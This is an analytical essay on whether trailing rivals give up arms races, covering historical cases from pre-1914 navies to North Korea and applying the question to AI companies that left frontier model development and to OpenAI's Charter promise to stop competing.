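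The most the leader would pay the trailing side to quit falls as the lead grows. It is 80 at a head start of 20 and zero at 100, when the trailing side would quit without payment. A trailing side that waits until its position is hopeless can therefore no longer get paid to quit.

Such a bargain faces the same commitment problem as a promise to a declining power. Once the trailing side has dismantled its programme, the leader has no reason to keep its word. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact designed to enforce itself, in which the trailing side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares its other discoveries. When technological dominance brings large rewards, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. A rival that is nearly level presumably values its chance of winning too highly to give it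 up, and one that is far behind isn't worth compensating. In Richardson's terms, a country that accepts such a pact stops while its reaction is still positive, because that is when its rival will offer something in return.

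## States that gave way and states that did not

Some past rivals stopped arming because they were paid, exhausted or threatened, and others refused to stop. The table lists eight cases and gives the leader's advantage in each, using the measure that shows it best.

| Trailing side | Leader's advantage | What it gave up | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany at sea, 1912 | 1.7 to 1 in modern battleships | Some battleship building, with no treaty | War in 1914 |
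| Japan at sea, 1922 | 1.7 to 1 in treaty tonnage | Equality with the US and British fleets | Japan gave notice after nearly 13 years |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | The only atomic bombs | Nothing | Its own bomb in 1949 |
| Czechoslovakia, 1938 | 5 to 1 in population | Its border regions | Germany took Prague within six months |
| Japan, 1941 | 5 to 1 in economic output | Nothing | It attacked |
| Soviet Union, 1962 | About 8 to 1 in nuclear warheads | Its missiles in Cuba | More long-range missiles than the US within ten years |
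| Soviet Union, 1987–90 | At least 2 to 1 in economic output | Missiles, tanks and 500,000 troops | Collapse of the state in 1991 |
| North Korea, since the 1990s | Now about 60 to 1 in economic output (South Korea) | A temporary freeze on plutonium | Its own bomb in 2006 |

The ratios in the table measure such different things that they can't be used to find a threshold. Even where the ratios are comparable, as in the two naval cases, states with the same ratio behaved quite differently.

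### Two navies at the same ratio

In 1898 and 1900 Germany passed laws to build a fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran its naval office, thought this would be enough to make Britain accept Germany as an equal. From 1906 the competition centred on dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship with far more heavy guns. Germany began building four large ships a year in 1908, and Britain responded with a bigger programme and new taxes. By 1914, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26. Germany was therefore only four ships short of its two-thirds target.

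Germany built fewer battleships after 1912, as Echevarria (2015) notes in *Strategy and Arms Races*, while two army bills added 166,000 troops. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, dates the shift in priority from the navy to the army to the winter of 1911–12. Germany had just come off badly in the Agadir crisis, a confrontation with France over Morocco. This suggested that its navy was a poor means of political pressure and that a stronger army might do better. Russia was also recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905. Two expensive arms races had pushed Germany's finances into deficit, and domestic critics kept pointing out that Britain could afford more ships.

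Germany's total defence budget, the measure Richardson used, rose by 40% in 1913, although a count of battleships alone would suggest that Germany had begun to submit. Germany did not accept any terms either, and talks in 1912 failed because neither side would sign an agreement to its disadvantage. 1914-1918-online also argues that losing the naval race contributed to panic among German elites about their country's place in the world, and that this panic was a necessary condition for Germany's brinkmanship in July 1914.

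Japan accepted terms at the Washington naval conference, agreeing to a battle fleet 60% the size of the American or British one. Its chief delegate, Admiral Kato, overrode angry naval officers in the delegation. Nakatani, of Teikyo University, reports that Kato cited Japan's finances and the need for good relations with the United States. In return he obtained Article XIX, which barred the three powers from further fortifying their Pacific islands. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this left Japan dominant in the western Pacific, because the American fleet could hardly fight there without major bases in Guam and the Philippines. The United States gave up little, since Congress would probably have refused to pay for those bases anyway.

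A trailing side can strike a bargain like this while its rival still has a reason to offer something in return, and this one lasted longer than most concessions. Naval dissenters began to challenge it in 1930. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty therefore lapsed after 31 December 1936. *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), a German record of treaties, prints the note. Japan now wanted a common upper limit for all navies instead of ratios, according to *Full Security*, a newspaper report of the time. Its government denied any intention of "naval aggrandisement" in a statement that the U.S. State Department later published. Within a year of the treaty's end, Japan had begun building the largest battleship in the world.

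The treaty ratio was the same in 1934 as in 1922, so the gap cannot explain why Japan changed its mind. Japan's politics had changed, and the army had seized Manchuria in 1931. In Richardson's terms, either Japan's submissiveness coefficient had fallen or its grievance had grown, but his equations treat both as constants.

### Czechoslovakia and the Soviet retreat

Czechoslovakia made a far larger concession than Japan did, and it was still arming when it made it. It had fortified its border with Germany, and in September 1938 it mobilised more than a million men. A week later, at Munich, Britain and France agreed with Germany and Italy that Czechoslovakia should hand over its largely German-speaking border regions. Britain and France had made clear that it would fight alone if it refused.

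The balance of forces thus changed within days, although no country's arsenal had changed. Richardson added up the arms of whole alliances, so by his method Czechoslovakia's side shrank as soon as its protectors withdrew. The concession then weakened Czechoslovakia further, because the surrendered regions contained its fortifications. When German troops entered Prague in March 1939, the Czech army did not resist. Munich is one of the clearest historical cases of the commitment problem, since Germany had promised that this was its last territorial demand in Europe.

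The Soviet retreat of the late 1980s looks more like Richardson's submission, because the trailing side reduced its arms while its rival remained strong. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 medium-range missiles and the United States destroyed 846. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and remove 10,000 tanks from service in Europe, and he asked for nothing in return.

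Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union gave way. Some point to cost. Western estimates put Soviet military spending at 15% of national output or more, against about 6% in the United States, and the Soviet economy had almost stopped growing. Others point to Western pressure, especially Ronald Reagan's military build-up and his plan for a missile shield. Still others stress the ideas of Gorbachev and his advisers, who believed that neither side could be secure while the other felt threatened.

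Timing counts against a simple version of the pressure argument. The CIA concluded in 1983 that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since the mid-1970s, so the slowdown began well before Reagan took office. The large cuts came in 1987 and 1988, after Congress had stopped the growth of the American defence budget. If American strength had frightened the Soviet leaders into disarming, the cuts would probably have begun earlier in the decade.

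The effects of cost and ideas are harder to separate. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline made retrenchment attractive even to officials who disliked the new thinking. Robert English replied that a different leader could have muddled through for years, and that Gorbachev's circle had formed its ideas before the economic crisis became acute. These claims can both be true, since decline may explain why some retrenchment was likely, and ideas may explain why it went so far and why Gorbachev asked for so little in return.

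The Soviet Union was behind the United States in wealth and technology but ahead in nuclear warheads, with about 40,000 to the American 23,000 in 1986. It could give up many weapons and still deter an attack, so it may have disarmed without being intimidated.

### Backing down, then rearming

In some of the clearest cases, a weaker state accepted terms and then armed faster. Russia eventually acquiesced in Austria-Hungary's 1908 annexation of Bosnia, largely because Russian forces were in no condition to risk a European war. Stevenson argues that this humiliation spurred Russia to rearm and to reorganise its army in 1910. He regards the reorganisation as the best candidate for the start of the land arms race before the First World War. In July 1914 Russia's war and navy ministers supported a firm line, and this time Russia did not back down. Echevarria describes the same reaction in Germany,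 whose leaders resolved after the Agadir crisis to be stronger next time.

In Richardson's equations, a beaten side can rearm once the stronger side's arsenal has shrunk. But Russia rearmed while Germany and Austria-Hungary were still strong. In his terms, the most likely explanation is that being forced to concede increased Russia's grievance. If so, a stronger side that uses its advantage to force a concession may undo the submission that advantage produced.

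The Soviet Union followed a similar course. It withdrew its missiles under American threats in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, then built up its arsenal. An arms agreement of 1972 allowed it about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles, against 1,054 for the United States. Humiliation was only part of the reason for the buildup. Soviet engineers were already working on some of the new missiles before the crisis, and the United States chose to stop adding to its own in 1967, which made it much easier for the Soviet Union to catch up.

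An even larger gap had not deterred the Soviet Union from building atomic bombs after 1945. For four years the United States was the only country that had them, so the relative gap was 100%. It had about 170 by the time of the first Soviet test in August 1949. In the version of Richardson's equations that uses ratios, a side with no arms, no grievance and σ above 1 never starts building, but Stalin's government set up a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima.

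The Soviet Union had plenty of grievance in Richardson's sense, and its spies reduced the cost of developing an atomic bomb. It also had a huge army in the middle of Europe. Its gap with the United States would be much smaller if soldiers and bombs were measured together, but nobody knows how many divisions equal one atomic bomb.

### Defiance against long odds

Japan in 1941 is the hardest case for the view that weakness makes states cautious. The American economy was about five times as large as Japan's and made more than ten times as much steel. The United States had also cut off most of Japan's oil, and it wanted Japan to withdraw its troops from China in return for restoring the supply.

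Japan's leaders knew about the disparity, and it was one of their reasons for attacking when they did. In late 1941 their fleet was still about 70% the size of the American one, but the United States had begun an enormous building programme, and Japanese naval planners expected the figure to fall to about 30% by 1944. Japan had ten aircraft carriers, while the United States had three in the Pacific. Japan was nearly equal at sea but about to fall far behind, which is the usual position of a state that launches a preventive attack. A model would need to include ships to show this temporary opportunity and steel to show the coming gap.

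North Korea has been far behind its rivals for decades but has never given way. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The agreement broke down in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. By 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that it had about 50 warheads. It has put its money into nuclear weapons, which make an invasion too dangerous, and has largely stopped competing with South Korea in modern tanks and aircraft. A comparison of conventional forces alone would therefore suggest submission.

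Smith borrows the "life-dinner principle" from Richard Dawkins and John Krebs. A rabbit chased by a fox is running for its life, while the fox is running only for its dinner, so natural selection acts more strongly on the rabbit. Smith applies the idea to wars such as Vietnam, where the weaker side won because it had more at stake. The same reasoning fits North Korea, whose rulers would probably not survive defeat. It fits Japan less well, because Japan's rulers could have kept their country by giving up their empire, though they seem to have regarded that as a kind of death too.

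### What the spending data show

The eight cases were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot show how often trailing states submit. Statistical studies cover more rivalries, but they also have selection problems.

The seven-race test by Hamblin and colleagues is the study most directly opposed to submission. They compared Richardson's linear model with a curved one in which the follower's arms are an exponential function of the leader's, so each equal addition by the leader provokes a larger response than the last. If the follower has 10 units when the leader has 50, and 20 when the leader has 100, it will have 40 when the leader has 150 and 80 when the leader has 200. The leader's arms are a power function of the follower's effort in the previous period. If the power were one half, the follower would have to quadruple its effort to make the leader double its arms.

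The data generally favoured the curved model. This fits poorly with Richardson's term, under which the response to each extra unit weakens from the start. But his submissiveness model was not one of the two tested, and the sample consisted of arms races, so it probably excluded countries that gave up early. The contest with a head start has the same selection effect.

In *Arms Race Modeling*, Majeski and Jones (1981) studied twelve pairs of countries commonly described as racing. They used statistical causality analysis to test whether one country's past spending helps to predict the other's once the second country's own past spending is known. In most pairs, the two sides' spending was independent. In the rest, the countries did seem to compete, but not in the way Richardson's standard equations describe.

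Independent budgets count against the linear model. They don't support the submissiveness model much either, because in that model a country ignores its rival only when the gap is exactly 1/σ. They fit better with the view, which Smith attributes to the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, that countries arm mainly for domestic reasons.

Smith's survey finds limited evidence of stable Richardson equations in data on spending or military capability. Last year's budget predicts this year's so well that adding the rival's budget explains little more. The results also depend on choices such as the exchange rate used to compare two countries' spending, and a researcher can adjust those choices until the results match a prior belief. Because every test combines the theory with assumptions about measurement and timing, a test may fail because the assumptions are wrong.

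Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, add that theory gives little reason to expect the coefficients to stay constant over time, and that the evidence largely confirms they don't. This is a serious problem for σ in particular, because a value estimated before a country falls far behind may no longer hold once the country has done so.

### Why a slowdown is hard to interpret

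Suppose a trailing navy cuts its programme from four battleships a year to two. It may have run out of money, given in to its rival, signed an agreement or switched its spending to submarines. All four explanations produce the same battleship figures, which economists call an identification problem. How the country reacts to the next change separates fatigue from submission, and it also identifies agreements and shifts to other weapons.

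| Reason for the slowdown | If the leader builds more | If money becomes easier | Spending on other weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Building picks up again | Building picks up again | Also under pressure |
| Submission | Building falls further | Little change | Also falls, if aimed at the same rival |
| Agreement | No change within the limits, a new race if the leader breaks them | No change until the agreement ends | May rise where the agreement sets no limit |
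| Shift to other weapons | Little change in battleships | Mostly benefits the other weapons | Rises |

On this test, Germany in 1912 was mainly shifting to other weapons, with some fatigue, and Japan in 1922 was keeping an agreement. Most real cases are harder to classify, including France in the 1890s. Germany's war ministry wanted the army law of 1893 to enlarge the army so much that France could not keep up, although the final version was less ambitious. French military spending then grew more slowly, as it would if France were submitting.

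Stevenson gives other reasons. France had reached the limit of the money and men it was politically feasible to raise, given its low birth rate. The nationalist movement around General Boulanger, which had called for revenge on Germany, had collapsed in 1889. France was also competing with Britain at sea. It had gained Russia as an ally, so it had less need to match Germany alone. Fatigue, a weaker grievance, a different rival and a new ally would all have slowed French arming against Germany, and annual budgets cannot be used to separate their effects. The German army's peacetime strength also stayed almost static, and the race ended without a war.

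Budgets broken down by type of weapon and intended enemy would reveal shifts that a total conceals. Data on plans would also help, because states respond to plans as well as purchases. Germany's navy law of 1900 set out a building programme for the next seventeen years, so Britain could react to ships that did not yet exist. Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000), in *The econometrics of arms races*, treat such expectations as one of the main difficulties in estimating these models. If a trailing country slows down because it expects the leader to pull away, the slowdown will come before the gap appears.

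Dunne and Smith apply Markov switching, a statistical method that allows for sudden changes in behaviour, to Greece and Turkey. The method assumes that a country moves between distinct patterns, such as racing and restraint, and estimates which pattern the country is in each year. It could more reliably identify when a trailing side stopped responding than a single equation with a constant σ could, but it would not show why.

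The most convincing test of submission would be a sudden rise or fall in the leader's strength that was unrelated to the trailing side and did not affect its finances. Russia's defeat by Japan in 1905 comes close, but it weakened the trailing side rather than the leader. Stevenson finds that the defeat also weakened the case for larger armies in Berlin and Vienna, which shows that a leader may relax when its rival collapses.

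Archives can settle some of the remaining questions. Government papers from before 1914 record the purposes of particular army laws, such as deterring an attack or doing better in the next crisis. Ministers don't always write down their real reasons, and few would describe themselves as overawed. But a cabinet that abandons a programme usually leaves some record of whether it did so because of the expense or because of the enemy's strength.

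### A lead too large to challenge

After the Soviet collapse, the United States had a larger lead over its nearest rivals than any other great power in modern history. Many scholars expected other states to form a counterweight, as they had against Napoleon. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that they would not, because the United States led in economic, military and technological strength at once and no single rival could hope to match it soon.

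A coalition would face further obstacles. If a leader has 100 units of power and five other states have 25 each, any four of them could equal the leader, but each would prefer to leave the burden to the others. If one of them arms, its neighbours will probably feel threatened before the United States does, because the United States is across an ocean. Brooks and Wohlforth later described this as a threshold beyond which balancing no longer restrains the leader. This threshold resembles Richardson's 1/σ, except that states hold back out of calculation rather than fear.

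Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne replied that such a lead only delays balancing, because unchecked power makes other states insecure and some of them grow faster than the leader. Robert Pape thought balancing had already begun in milder forms, such as diplomatic obstruction and refusing the use of bases. Brooks and Wohlforth objected that ordinary disagreement would explain most of his examples. Nuno Monteiro accepted that the American lead might last, but argued in 2011 that it would not bring peace, because weak states hostile to the leader have no other great power to protect them. This gives them a strong reason to acquire nuclear weapons, and North Korea fits his argument well.

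An older attempt to discourage rivals by building a large lead failed. In 1889 Britain announced its two-power standard, which its navy already met. Echevarria notes that the aim was to set a standard too high for any other country to meet. France and Russia responded by raising their naval spending. Britain added more battleships, and Japan and the United States soon entered the competition. The announcement had made a large navy a mark of great-power status. Jane's Fighting Ships, a standard reference book, ranked Germany's navy fifth in 1906 and second by 1913. However, the British lead was narrower than the one Wohlforth described and existed only at sea.

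China's growth is a more direct test. By SIPRI's estimates, the United States spent about 14 times as much as China on its military in 2000 and a little over three times as much in 2024. The gap as a share of their combined spending fell from about 87% to 52%. In dollars, the gap more than doubled, from roughly $300 billion to $680 billion, and it grew even after adjusting for inflation. Under Richardson's original formula, this widening gap should have discouraged China. Under the ratio version, China should have become less submissive as it caught up. That is closer to what happened, but it does not explain why China began catching up from so far behind.

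Economic growth is the simplest explanation for the rise in China's military spending, but China's choice of weapons suggests that it was also reacting to the United States. By SIPRI's estimates, military spending stayed at a little under 2% of output, so it grew because the economy did, and it could have grown that way even if China had not been reacting. In 1996, after China had fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups and China could do little about it. China then invested heavily in submarines and in missiles that can threaten carriers, much as Russia had rearmed after the Bosnian crisis.

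Part of Wohlforth's argument still holds. For many years no coalition tried to match the United States, and China avoided open rivalry while it was weak. But a state that puts off a challenge can still acquire the means to make one later, and the large American lead did not prevent China from doing so.

Stevenson considers the crossover point the most dangerous stage of an arms race, and he mentions China's nearing American strength as a possible example. Germany went to war in 1870 and 1914 when it believed it was about to lose its lead. Its generals had similar fears in the late 1880s, and the elder Moltke, chief of the general staff, wanted to attack Russia, but Bismarck overruled him.

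## AI developers that fell behind

An AI company can stop racing more safely than a state can, because its rivals have no armies. It can also give up only part of the race, by no longer trying to build frontier models (those at or near the best capability yet reached) while still selling AI products. Most of the companies that supposedly dropped out of the AI race did this.

### Companies that left the frontier

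| Company | Date | Money | What it did instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million from Microsoft | Sold AI software to businesses |
| Adept | June 2024 | About $330 million from Amazon | Sold office automation built on its existing models |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion from Google | Ran its chatbots on other developers' models |
| Aleph Alpha | By September 2024 | No payment for leaving | Sold software for running any developer's models |
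| 01.AI | January 2025 | No known payment for leaving | Trained smaller models, then sold services built on DeepSeek's |
| Apple | January 2026 | About $1 billion a year, paid to Google | Used Google's Gemini as the basis for its own models |

(The sums in the first three rows and the last are press estimates.)

Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. On 7 March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 using 40% of the training computation. Twelve days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and several colleagues, and most of the staff followed. Microsoft paid mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. That November the new chief executive, Sean White, said that Inflection would no longer compete to build the next generation of models, although it had claimed in March to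 be close to GPT-4.

Adept struck a similar deal with Amazon, and Character.AI did so with Google. Both blamed the cost of training. Adept, which was building software agents for office work, said that continuing would have meant focusing on raising money for its models rather than on the agents. Character.AI's interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that frontier training had become too expensive even for a start-up with a very large budget.

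The other two start-ups dropped out of the race without a larger company hiring their founders. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had announced more than $500 million of funding in 2023, though much of it was research money and orders rather than equity. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg a year later that having a European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI in Beijing, concluded that only the largest technology companies could afford to keep training the largest models. Part of his training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba.

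Apple is a poor fit for this group because it never had a frontier model to abandon. It chose Gemini after an evaluation, saying that Google's technology was the most capable foundation for Apple's own models. It still develops smaller models that run on its devices.

### Companies that spent more

Meta responded to falling behind by spending far more. After its Llama 4 models were poorly received in April 2025, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each. Its capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025, and it planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026. Some of that money pays for data centres that serve Meta's advertising business, so not all of the increase was a reaction to Llama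 4.

Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it a month later. The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from the chip-equipment maker ASML, and released Mistral Large 3 that December. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund, used nearly three times as much computation to train its V4 Pro model as it had used for V3 sixteen months earlier, according to estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI.

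Epoch also combines results from more than 50 tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150 on this index. Three of these companies released models in the same month, so their positions are easy to compare.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score | Best score at the time | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark | 8 April | 154.6 | 157.9 | About 4 months |
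| xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April | 148.9 | 157.9 | At least 8 months |
| DeepSeek's V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.7 | 161.3 | At least 8 months |

The last column, calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates, gives the time between a model's release and the earlier release of the leading model that had already reached the same score. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the gap between Meta and the leader could be larger or close to zero.

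xAI kept spending even as it fell further behind. In July 2025 its Grok 4 matched a score that OpenAI's o3 had reached about three months earlier, whereas Grok 4.3 was at least eight months late. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since Epoch's (speculative) estimates give Grok 4 more than seven times the training computation of GPT-5. Under Richardson's term a widening gap should have weakened xAI's response, but there is no sign of that in what it raised.

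By the time DeepSeek released V4 Pro, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had all released models with slightly higher scores. Other Chinese developers evidently did not conclude from 01.AI's departure that the race was lost, although Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023.

### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Those models led for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that the jumps have become smaller and more frequent.

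But a new leading model sometimes comes from the company that was already ahead. In Epoch's July 2026 scores, OpenAI's models led from 10 June 2025 to the end of June 2026, except for 23 days in November and December when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Most changes of leader in that period were from one OpenAI model to another. Globaia, in an undated count from Epoch's data, finds that the record has passed from one laboratory to another 12 times since GPT-4. Changes of company are more relevant than changes of model to a rival deciding whether to quit.

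OpenAI's long lead depended on small margins. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, well within the margin of error. Epoch also re-estimates old scores as new results arrive. Google would have led for another two weeks in February and March 2026 on the scores Epoch published in May, but not on the July scores. If Epoch counted only statistically significant changes, some leads would be moderately longer.

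A developer that is behind on the index's combined score may still have the best model for a large group of customers. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranked first on the index, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes that it did not lead on software engineering.

Followers can also build on open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify. Epoch AI estimates that between January and late May 2026 the best of these were on average four months behind the best closed models, compared with three months in its earlier study. In this estimate, an open model has caught up when the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the average delay is six months. Even that may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, and because closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest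 models.

### Why short leads discourage less

Falling behind discourages a competitor mainly when it has no hope of overtaking the leader in time to win the prize. The leading AI model keeps its place for a median of seven weeks, so a new one appears about seven times a year. A developer with a one-in-five chance of producing each new leader would have a 79% chance of leading at least once in the year, while a one-in-fifty chance each time would give it 13%. OpenAI's run shows that developers' chances are far from equal, but a well-funded follower can reasonably hope to lead at some point.

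The race for customers is unlike an all-pay contest. A developer that leads for seven weeks does not win the whole market, because customers who have built their software around another model may wait for its next version rather than switch, and a slightly weaker model can sell at a lower price. Followers also save money by learning from the leader's released products.

### Whether automated research could lengthen leads

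This could change if AI systems took over much of the work of AI research. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and its best model doubles the speed of its research. If the follower has no comparable model, the leader makes two years of ordinary progress in the next twelve months while the follower makes one, so the lead grows from four months of ordinary work to sixteen. If both have such a model, the lead stays at four months of ordinary work, but the follower can do that work in two months. Automated research therefore lengthens the lead if the leader keeps it private, but reduces the number of months the follower is behind if everyone can buy it.

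The outcome depends on how long a developer can use its best model before selling access, and on whether rivals can make a near-copy. It also depends on computing power, because generating ideas faster helps less when there are too few chips to test them. A follower with more chips might gain more from automated research than the leader.

Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up work at a leading developer. In Epoch AI's analysis of contributions to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. The analysis covers only one software project and does not compare OpenAI with its rivals. If Anthropic's or Google's programmers sped up just as much, OpenAI gained no extra lead from the speedup.

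Even without faster research, followers might quit if they expected the winner of the next stage to keep its lead for good. They might equally spend everything they had to avoid missing out, and Meta's budget looks more like this second reaction.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, says that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

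OpenAI's clause differs from Richardson's submission in that the size of the gap doesn't matter. A rival far ahead of OpenAI but ten years from AGI would not meet the typical condition, whereas one slightly ahead and nearly finished might. The rival's character also matters, since OpenAI owes nothing to a careless leader. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the clause is like a promise to feel almost no enmity towards a safe winner. A team without enmity gains nothing by cutting precautions to overtake such a rival.

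OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited the promise as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI's December 2024 plan to restructure as a more conventional company did not mention the promise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the restructuring, then required the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this a key concession, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a critical assessment of the deal. The statement also points out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would need to be to bind the company legally.

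In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles. Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the document no longer mentions stepping aside, and instead describes working with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also promises to be open about when and why its principles change. That June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work.

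Desmarais's article goes further than the evidence when it concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, with the clause unchanged, and the agreements with the attorneys general still require the company to follow it. Leaving a promise out of a new document does not withdraw it, though it may show how much the company still cares about it. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked in September that OpenAI's first annual report on its mission confirm the commitment and explain what the company has done to prepare to carry it out.

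There are good reasons to doubt that OpenAI would honour this commitment. It would presumably judge for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to AGI. Suppose it put a rival's chance of reaching AGI within two years at 60% and its own at 55%. The rival would meet the typical condition, but OpenAI could argue that the rival had not come close first. While leads are small and change often, OpenAI will usually be able to make this argument.

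OpenAI has not seemed very eager to help rivals so far. The Information reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its $6.6 billion funding round to stop backing several competitors, including Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Both companies present themselves as focused on safety. The request was not contractually binding, and it did not breach OpenAI's Charter unless one of the competitors was already close to AGI. But it does show OpenAI trying to make a rival's progress harder before the Charter's commitment to help a rival applied.

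The agreements require OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders, when they decide safety and security issues. Whether to stop competing, which these directors would have to decide, might count as such an issue, but OpenAI has not published how it defines the term. As of September 2026, all but one of the directors of the nonprofit that oversees the company also sat on the company's board. An agreement between two leading competitors might also need to satisfy competition authorities.

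Employees may also refuse to go along with a decision to concede. After OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it discussed a merger with Anthropic that could have put Anthropic's chief executive in charge of OpenAI. Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, reported Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement". According to Semafor, Microsoft blocked Altman's removal by threatening to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow him. A leadership crisis prompted the merger talks, so they did not test the clause, but the episode suggests that a board that decided to concede could lose the people and knowledge it had promised to put at the rival's disposal.

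### Money, staff or a cheaper model

Lack of money is the reason companies give most often for leaving the frontier. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes how much small AI companies depend on large technology companies for capital, computing power and a route to customers. Leaving for lack of money looks like Richardson's fatigue, which does not depend on the rival.

Yet the cost of a frontier model depends heavily on what rivals do. If the leaders had stopped at the level of GPT-4, Inflection would, by its own account, have nearly caught up without another large round of spending. The prospect that the leaders would keep going made the race unaffordable. The same probably applies to Character.AI and 01.AI, whose existing models did not become more expensive to own. These companies' decisions look like a calculated form of submission, in which the weaker side gives way because closing the gap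 would cost more than the prize is worth, and Aleph Alpha's founder came close to saying so.

Easier funding should revive a company held back by fatigue but not one that has submitted. Investors put far more into AI after 2024, and none of the five start-ups is known to have returned to frontier training. This is only weak evidence of submission, because most of the new money went to other companies and three of the five had already lost many of their best researchers. Mistral did receive new funding, and it carried on.

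Hiring away a company's staff fits neither description well, because the company stops competing but its researchers go on working for somebody else. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, and Microsoft under Suleyman began training large models of its own. There were three fewer competitors, but the total effort may not have fallen at all. Microsoft was relying on OpenAI for its best models and Amazon was behind the leaders, so both were buying help to catch up, and these were not clearly cases of a leader paying a follower to quit.

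Apple most clearly shows the effect of access to a leader's model. The reported price of Gemini is about a seventieth of Meta's capital spending in 2025. This comparison exaggerates the saving, since Meta's money buys much more than one model, but Apple did have a cheap alternative to competing. States in an arms race rarely have this option, because few would sell their best weapons to a rival. Apple's purchase fits Richardson's idea of trade as cooperation better than it fits fatigue or submission. If Google improves Gemini, Apple has less reason to build a rival model, but only because it can buy a better one.

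Meta could have made the same purchase, at least in principle, but it did not want to depend on another company. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that years of building apps under Apple's rules had convinced him that Meta needed control of its own technology. In Richardson's equations, that motive would be a grievance. Meta also has less fatigue than a start-up because its advertising business is very profitable, and Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. Submissiveness alone therefore cannot explain the difference between Meta and Inflection.

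Buying from a leader is also easier to reverse than submission, if the buyer keeps enough of its own researchers. Apple could change suppliers or try to build a frontier model if Google raised its price or withdrew access. A start-up that has sold a licence to its technology and lost its founders would have to start almost from nothing.

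## Would a trailing power concede an AI race?

Apple lost little by leaving the frontier, because Google was willing to sell it a model. A government that relied on a rival for its most powerful technology would risk its independence as well as its money. It would also have options that no company has, including attacking the rival.

### What a trailing state can do

A state that has fallen behind in AI can respond in at least six ways, and it can combine them.

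| Response | Its own AI effort | Effect on the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race on | Grows | Has to spend more to stay ahead |
| Copy or steal | Grows at lower cost | Loses part of its lead |
| Adopt the leader's systems | Shrinks or moves to applications | Gains a customer and some control |
| Bargain | Slows within agreed limits | Pays or accepts limits in return |
| Sabotage or attack | May not change | Loses time, equipment or people |
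| Submit | Shrinks as the lead grows | None |

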